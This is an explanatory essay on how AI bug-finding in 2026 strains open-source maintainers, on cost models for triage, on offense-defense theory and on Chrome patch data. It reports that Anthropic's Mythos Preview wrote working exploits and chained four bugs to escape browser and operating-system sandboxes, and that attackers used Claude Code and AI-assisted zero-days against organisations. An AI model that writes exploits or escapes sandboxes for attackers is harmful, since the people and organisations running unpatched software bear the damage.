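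Anthropic pays six security companies to check its findings. They reproduce each bug, judge how serious it is and write the report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. The confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. At curl, 91 percent of the findings in Anthropic's scan pointed to real problems, but the maintainers accepted only 11 percent as vulnerabilities. A high confirmation rate therefore doesn't mean that maintainers will accept most findings as vulnerabilities, though curl is unusually well tested and other projects may have more serious bugs left.

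In April's small sample, the reviewers agreed with 89 percent of the models' severity ratings. By late May, Anthropic and the companies had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 1,094, or 62 percent.

Checking has also become a bottleneck. The outside companies had checked only 1,862 of the reports that maintainers had received by November. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic has not yet reported some confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

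Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. Anthropic also reported the same bug twice to some maintainers. In November it lowered its totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)).

### Fewer reports, or reports with patches

In Chrome's automated triage, a second agent criticises the first one's findings. This suits a single company because its developers can write down which inputs the code should trust. An outsider scanning hundreds of projects has to infer which inputs each one should trust.

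GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot, codenamed MDASH, that filtered AI bug findings on behalf of other people's open-source projects. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the pilot held back 95 percent of the findings. Filtering this strictly saves maintainers a great deal of work, but it may also remove some real bugs.

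Since 29 July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches to some of its reports. When a fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ program, OSS-Fuzz sends the crash details and the source code to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender investigates several possible explanations at once, settles on a cause and writes a patch. Google then checks that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the existing tests still pass. During the trial period, a Google engineer also reads every patch (Kilian and Ingram). Google withholds patches from projects whose rules forbid AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

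Experts rejected 20 of the 53 AI-written patches that had passed every automatic test on the AI Cyber Challenge's planted bugs, so Google has good reason to have people review patches during the trial. If it ends the review afterwards, maintainers will have to catch such mistakes themselves.

This is close to what FFmpeg's volunteers had asked for. It would help curl less, because curl's maintainers spend most of their time deciding whether a report matters, and most of curl's vulnerabilities are not the kinds of error CodeMender handles in OSS-Fuzz. Some of the patches in Anthropic's scan of curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the scan, the team had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs found by the scan.

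### "Bugonomics"

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the ability to check, fix and release is now what limits software security. They use "bugonomics" for the study of what it costs to find, prove and repair bugs, and they divide the cost of a search into five parts:

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C*<sub>G</sub> + *C*<sub>V</sub> + *C*<sub>I</sub> + *C*<sub>R</sub> + *C*<sub>T</sub>

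Getting from a possible bug to a released fix takes effort in generating possible bugs (G), validating them (V), showing what harm they could do (I), preparing a fix and tests (R), and the maintainer's work of setting priorities, reviewing the fix and releasing it (T). Language models have greatly reduced the effort of generating possible bugs. If the other steps take as much effort as before, they make up a growing share of the total.

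Their main example is Anthropic's first search of Firefox, which produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, or about five reports for each vulnerability. Anthropic did not publish the cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report and costs between $100 and $250 an hour:

112 × (0.5 to 2 hours) × ($100 to $250) = $5,600 to $56,000

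That comes to between $255 and $2,545 for each vulnerability. Mozilla or Anthropic would have had to pay for this work even if the model had cost nothing to run. Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that the range depends entirely on the assumed times and wages. Two hours may be too low, since curl's team spent up to 12 hours on a single report in 2025.

Stenberg's slides quote a more extreme example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. No sensible team would review every finding by hand, so the example is mainly an argument for filtering.

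Anthropic similarly wrote in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities. But some companies are less limited by this than others. Mozilla and Google both fixed security bugs in their browsers much faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic reports that its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code with paid staff, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on private coordination between strangers. The main limit is therefore probably the time of the few people who know a project well enough to judge a report and approve a change to the code, rather than the time it takes to write patches.

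Pesoli and colleagues blame this partly on companies that rely on open-source software without paying for its upkeep. People made the same complaint after Heartbleed in 2014. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers triage and fix the new reports, according to the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, TNW (2026) reported. If these are credits for using its models, they can help maintainers draft and test patches, but they do not pay for the time people spend reviewing those patches.

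### Patching in a hurry

A slow fix leaves users exposed, but a hasty one can break a working system. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw in the older version.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that such patching can itself cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

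curl's maintainers had weighed the same risk in September, after they confirmed the serious HTTP/2 bug. They normally leave eight weeks between releases. They shortened the gap to six and went no further, because they were afraid of making new mistakes if they rushed.

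## Who gains from better bug-finding, and does the supply of bugs run down?

Attackers can use the same tools as maintainers, so finding more bugs makes software safer only if the fixes reach users before the attacks do. Anthropic and Mozilla both draw on the history of fuzzing and expect defenders to win this race. Anthropic argues that fuzzers helped attackers at first but later became mainly a defensive tool. Mozilla argues that a program contains a limited number of bugs and that defenders can now find them all.

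### The argument from precedent

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that when companies first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people feared attackers might use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. But AFL and similar fuzzers later became an essential part of defence, and OSS-Fuzz now uses them to protect important open-source projects. The researchers believe the same will eventually happen with language models.

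They accept that attackers may gain more in the short term, particularly if AI companies release strong models carelessly. In the long term, they expect defenders to use the models more efficiently and to fix bugs before new code ships. The point about new code is more convincing, because a bug fixed before release never exposes anyone.

In March Mozilla compared bug-finding by language models to the early days of fuzzing, with a large backlog of bugs to clear. By April, after Mythos Preview had searched Firefox, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite". It explained that until then browser makers could only hope to make attacks very expensive. An attacker needs just one way in, and can spend months of expert work finding a bug that the defender's automatic tools missed. If machines can find every bug that people can, the attacker loses most of that advantage.

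Mozilla warned in a footnote that new bugs might appear as fast as the models find old ones if AI tools write more of the code and people stop understanding it.

Neither organisation is a neutral judge. Anthropic sells the models, and Mozilla was working closely with it.

### What attackers did with fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues name no attackers who used fuzzers. Attackers rarely explain how they found a bug, so there is little public evidence, and most of it is indirect. For example, a hacking-contest team and a surveillance company already had the two easiest of Jurczyk's Windows font bugs, but they could have found them by fuzzing or by reading the code.

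Published counts of zero-days used in attacks did not fall as fuzzing spread. Project Zero's list of zero-days that researchers have caught attackers using never had more than 28 entries for a year between 2014 and 2020, but had 58 for 2021. Google's threat analysts, who cover more kinds of product, counted 63 in 2022, about 100 in 2023, and between 75 and 90 in each of the next two years. Project Zero thought that better detection and more disclosure explained most of the 2021 jump. If so, many earlier attacks went uncounted, and the true trend could be flat or downward.

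Prices for exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to carry out an attack, give clearer evidence. In 2012 *Forbes* published a price list on which an iPhone exploit cost $100,000 to $250,000. In 2024 *TechCrunch* reported that a broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for one. By then governments wanted more of these exploits and phone makers had added many defences besides fuzzing, so nobody can say how much of the increase fuzzing caused.

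The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. While fuzzing spread, attacks on the best-tested products became much more expensive but did not stop.

### When better tools help the attacker

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their model of attacks on software, growing investment favours the attacker at first, but favours the defender once investment is high enough.

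A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and the attacker and the defender each find any given one with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use only the bugs that it found and the defender missed, and their average number is

10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the defender almost certainly doesn't know about a bug that the attacker finds, so giving everyone a better tool mostly helps the attacker. Above *p* = 0.5, the defender finds most of the bugs the attacker finds, and the number of bugs the attacker can use falls as *p* rises.

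This assumes that every computer receives every fix. If only a share *u* of computers do, the average number of bugs that the attacker can use against a given computer is

10 × *p* × (1 − *u* × *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given bug | Usable bugs if all computers get the fixes | Usable bugs if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.95 |
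| 99% | 0.1 | 5.0 |

If every computer installs the patches, better tools eventually make the program almost safe. If half of the computers stay unpatched, better tools never help the average user, although the patched computers become much safer.

Real searches overlap more than independent ones would, because everyone tends to find the easy bugs first. The defender therefore removes more of the attacker's bugs than the formula suggests. How many more depends on how often two groups find the same bug. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of such vulnerabilities in a year, and that an exploit lasted almost seven years on average. That rate put defenders somewhere near the top of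 the table, where better tools can help attackers first.

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled the race between discovering vulnerabilities and patching them in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). They found that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders. Automatic exploit-writing also helped attackers more than automatic patch-writing helped defenders. Installing patches faster could have a larger effect than either kind of automation.

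These results come from changing a model's inputs to represent possible advances, so they are not forecasts. But the conclusion about installing patches is hard to dispute, because a patch protects no one until someone installs it, however quickly a language model wrote it.

### Sparse or dense?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, defenders eventually win because they run out of bugs to find. The security engineer Eric Rescorla had doubted that bugs run out in practice. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), he examined public records of vulnerabilities and could not rule out that the rate at which people found them in a given program stayed constant for years. If finding a bug barely reduces the number left, publishing it may help attackers more than users.

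Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this on OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They took the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 62 percent were already in the code when the period began. People reported these old vulnerabilities less often over time, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. But the decline was slow, since the median lifetime of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years.

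A falling number of reports can also mean that current methods can't find the remaining bugs. In 1998, when Ozment and Schechter's data begin, OpenBSD's developers added the faulty TCP code that Mythos Preview later found. The bug was present for nearly the whole study, and nobody reported it for another twenty years after the study ended.

In a 2014 speech at the Black Hat conference, the security researcher Dan Geer raised the underlying question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand.

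Whether the supply of bugs runs down seems to depend on the search method. Fuzzing an old project soon yields very little, which makes its bugs look sparse, but a new method can then find many more. Curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year by November, even though Mythos Preview had found only one minor bug in the spring, which suggested that few were left.

New code also adds bugs as old ones are fixed. In their study of OSS-Fuzz, Keller and colleagues found little sign that developers add fewer bugs over time. Firefox has a finite number of defects on any given day, as Mozilla says, but that number will fall only if its developers remove bugs faster than they add them.

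### Chrome's fixes did not fall after June

Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 suggest that Firefox had a large backlog of security bugs, but one extraordinary month is not enough to tell whether the backlog is shrinking. Google publishes the number of security fixes in every new version of Chrome, which provides data over a longer period.

Chrome releases contained few security fixes at the start of the year. Mondoo (2026), a security company that keeps copies of Google's notices, lists 10 for version 144 in January and 11 for version 145 in February. By June, its count for version 149 was 429. Two news reports disagree about version 150. Le Monde Informatique's *Chrome 150 corrige plus de 380 vulnérabilités dont 15 critiques* gives 382 fixes, and Antipov (2026), in *Критические дыры в GPU, WebUSB и Bluetooth*, gives 433. Poireault (2026), in *Google Releases Patches for 370 Vulnerabilities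 in Chrome 151*, reports 370 for version 151, released in late July. The later figures come from Google's series of notices, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026).

| Version | Released in 2026 | Security fixes | Weeks since the previous version | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2 June | 429 | About 4 | 107 |
| 150 | About 1 July | 382 or 433 | About 4 | 96 or 108 |
| 151 | Late July | 370 | About 4 | 93 |
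| 152 | 25 August | 327 | About 4 | 82 |
| 153 | 8 September | 230 | 2 | 115 |
| 154 | 22 September | 108 | 2 | 54 |
| 155 | 6 October | 247 | 2 | 124 |
| 156 | 20 October | 353 | 2 | 177 |
| 157 | 3 November | 213 | 2 | 107 |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 | 2 | 102 |

The number of fixes per week rose, averaging about 95 for versions 149 to 152 and 113 for versions 153 to 158. The number per version fell by almost half from version 149 to version 153, but this doesn't show that the supply of bugs was running down. With version 153, Google began to release new versions every two weeks instead of every four, so each had half as long to accumulate fixes.

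Google listed 108 fixes for version 154. The count more than doubled in the next release, reached 353 two weeks later in version 156, and then fell to 213 in version 157. Anyone who watched only these autumn releases could have been misled about the trend in either direction, because two weeks is a short period and the total can change a lot depending on when a few dozen fixes are ready.

The table leaves out Google's interim updates between versions, which also fix bugs and vary greatly in size. Mondoo lists 79 fixes in one update in May, and Google (2026) lists 33 in another in June. Updates in the autumn had 32 fixes (Google on 29 September), 37 (Cubbins (2026), in *Google rolls out new Chrome 155 update with 37 security fixes*), 52 (Google on 27 October) and one (Google on 23 November).

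Google's total of 1,072 fixes for versions 149 and 150 allows a fairer comparison. It is 210 to 261 higher than the counts for the two main releases, presumably because it includes interim updates. That is 134 fixes a week. Counting the four autumn updates along with versions 153 to 158 gives at least 123 a week. Google was therefore fixing security bugs at roughly the same rate in November as in June, despite the changes of schedule.

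### Old reports and new critical bugs

A steady rate of fixing does not prove a steady rate of discovery. Google's notice for version 153 of Chrome gives the date it received each report, and about 150 of the 230 bugs had been reported before July, two of them in 2022. In September, Chrome's developers were still fixing bugs found in the spring or earlier. If discovery had slowed over the summer, the number of fixes would hardly have shown it yet.

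The most serious bugs are a more current measure of what researchers are finding, because Google fixes them first. All five critical bugs in version 153 were reported in August. Version 158 had six critical bugs and 62 high-severity ones, according to *Chrome 158 Patches 204 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Google's notice shows that the six critical bugs were reported between 15 September and 26 October, so researchers were still finding critical bugs half a year after the surge began.

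Google credits four of those six to Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, and mentions Claude's help with two of them. OpenAI's Codex Security, another AI tool, reported one of the six critical bugs in version 156. Google's own agents had already searched Chrome's code several times. The notices do not give the age of the code, so either those agents had missed these bugs or developers had just added them. Both explanations suggest that Chrome was not close to running out of bugs.

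They do not refute Mozilla's claim, because Chrome is enormous and a supply of bugs that will last two more years is still finite. But a company planning its work could not have used the figures up to November to predict when the supply would end.

Google is also trying to prevent new bugs in Chrome. It says that scanning all of Chrome cannot keep up with how fast developers change it, so its models also check individual changes. Google is rewriting some of the most error-prone parts in Rust, including code that reads images and fonts, and has converted much of its C++ so that the compiler checks the limits of each buffer. Ninety-seven percent of the Chrome code that Google wrote itself now compiles without warnings about unsafe buffers.

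Such changes prevent a whole class of mistakes, including ones that no tool has found yet, but they leave gaps. Mythos Preview found a memory-safety error in a program written in a memory-safe language, in one of the places where the programmer had to turn off the protection to communicate with the hardware.

### Models can also write the exploit

When a fuzzer crashes a program, an attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit. For a modern browser this is slow, specialised work, and its difficulty protected users from many of the bugs that fuzzers found. Language models reduce that protection because they can write exploits as well as find bugs.

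Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned the bugs it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically for this. According to the researchers, the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at writing patches.

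Those tests left out the browser's sandbox, but in a separate case Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape the sandboxes of both a browser and the operating system. Defenders can also use a working exploit to settle whether a bug matters, a question that takes up much of the time of maintainers like curl's. But an attacker gains more from each exploit, because a defender with a good bug report can write the fix without one. This agrees with Lohn and Jackson's model.

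Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview at first so that defenders could fix the most important software before others had a similar model. By contrast, anyone could download AFL from the first day. Microsoft kept SAGE in-house, but it mainly protected Microsoft's own products.

A restriction like this helps only while outsiders lack comparable tools, and in Chrome's case they soon had them. On 12 June, two months after Anthropic's announcement, an outside researcher working with OpenAI's Codex Security reported a high-severity use-after-free bug in V8, which Google listed in its notice for version 151. In August the AI security company XBOW reported another high-severity bug. Both wanted Google to fix the bugs, but their reports show what other groups could find by then. The restriction also left out most small projects, whose users needed the head start just as much.

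### What attackers have done with language models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The model did most of the work, including writing exploits, while people made the main decisions. Anthropic did not report that the model had found any zero-days.

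Google's threat analysts described such a case in May 2026. A criminal group had a zero-day exploit that the analysts believed an AI model had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in an open-source tool for managing servers. The group had planned to use it on many victims, but Google thought its intervention might have prevented this.

The flaw was a logic error of a kind that ordinary fuzzers miss, so the history of fuzzing is a poor guide to how attackers will find such bugs. Google inferred the use of AI largely from the style of the attack code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

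These cases come from companies that watch for attacks and sell AI models. Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines leave fewer traces, so the number of published cases is a minimum.

### From a published fix to an installed one

An attacker can use an N-day instead of finding a new bug. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed but that some computers still have. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what vulnerability the developers fixed.

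Programs could do part of the work of turning a patch into an attack long before language models. David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that a program could take a Microsoft patch and construct an input that triggered the bug, in some cases within minutes. The time users had to install a patch before attacks began was also already shrinking. The security company Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at five days in 2023.

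Language models may shorten it further, since Mythos Preview can turn N-days into working exploits. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can also work from public clues about a vulnerability before its developers have announced it, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a bug secret until users can get the fix, but open-source developers usually write and discuss fixes in public. He concludes that projects need to patch and release faster.

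Chrome has this problem too, because its code is public. Google says a fix typically takes weeks to get from the public code to the version most people use, though it releases fixes for severe bugs sooner. At its fastest, the company can assess a bug, fix it, test the fix and release it in one or two days. The browser then downloads the update in the background, but the old version keeps running until the user restarts it, which many people put off because they have work open.

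Google has shortened several of these delays. Besides the two-week schedule for new versions, it releases security updates weekly and is trying out two security updates a week. From version 150 on, Chrome on a Mac restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, so that most updates would need no restart.

Google releases new versions of Chrome gradually because a faulty update could break the browser for billions of people. On 2 December, version 159 went to a small percentage of users (Sista, 2026, *Early Stable Update for Desktop*). Attackers can study the changes while everyone else waits for the update.

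Some users deliberately stay on older versions. Google offers a long-term version of ChromeOS, its operating system for laptops, to organisations that want fewer changes. Google received a report of CVE-2026-17693, a flaw in how Chrome handles files, on 28 May and fixed it in the ordinary desktop browser in late July. Wu, of Google's ChromeOS team, did not list it among the fixes for the long-term version until August. By then, Google had published the flaw's number, its severity and the part of the browser it affected.

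Google concludes that these measures keep the advantage "firmly with defenders". That may be true for Chrome, because Google controls how bugs are found, fixed and patched on users' machines, and most copies update automatically. It is much less likely to be true for a router, a hospital device or an old phone whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. In January 2017, almost three years after the Heartbleed bug was fixed, the search engine Shodan found about 200,000 machines on the internet that were still vulnerable to it.

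Owners of such machines gain nothing when a model finds another bug in the software and the software's developers publish a fix. Keeping the bug secret wouldn't protect them for long either, because attackers can search for it with similar models. They can only replace the machines or take them off the internet, and better bug-finding doesn't make either easier.
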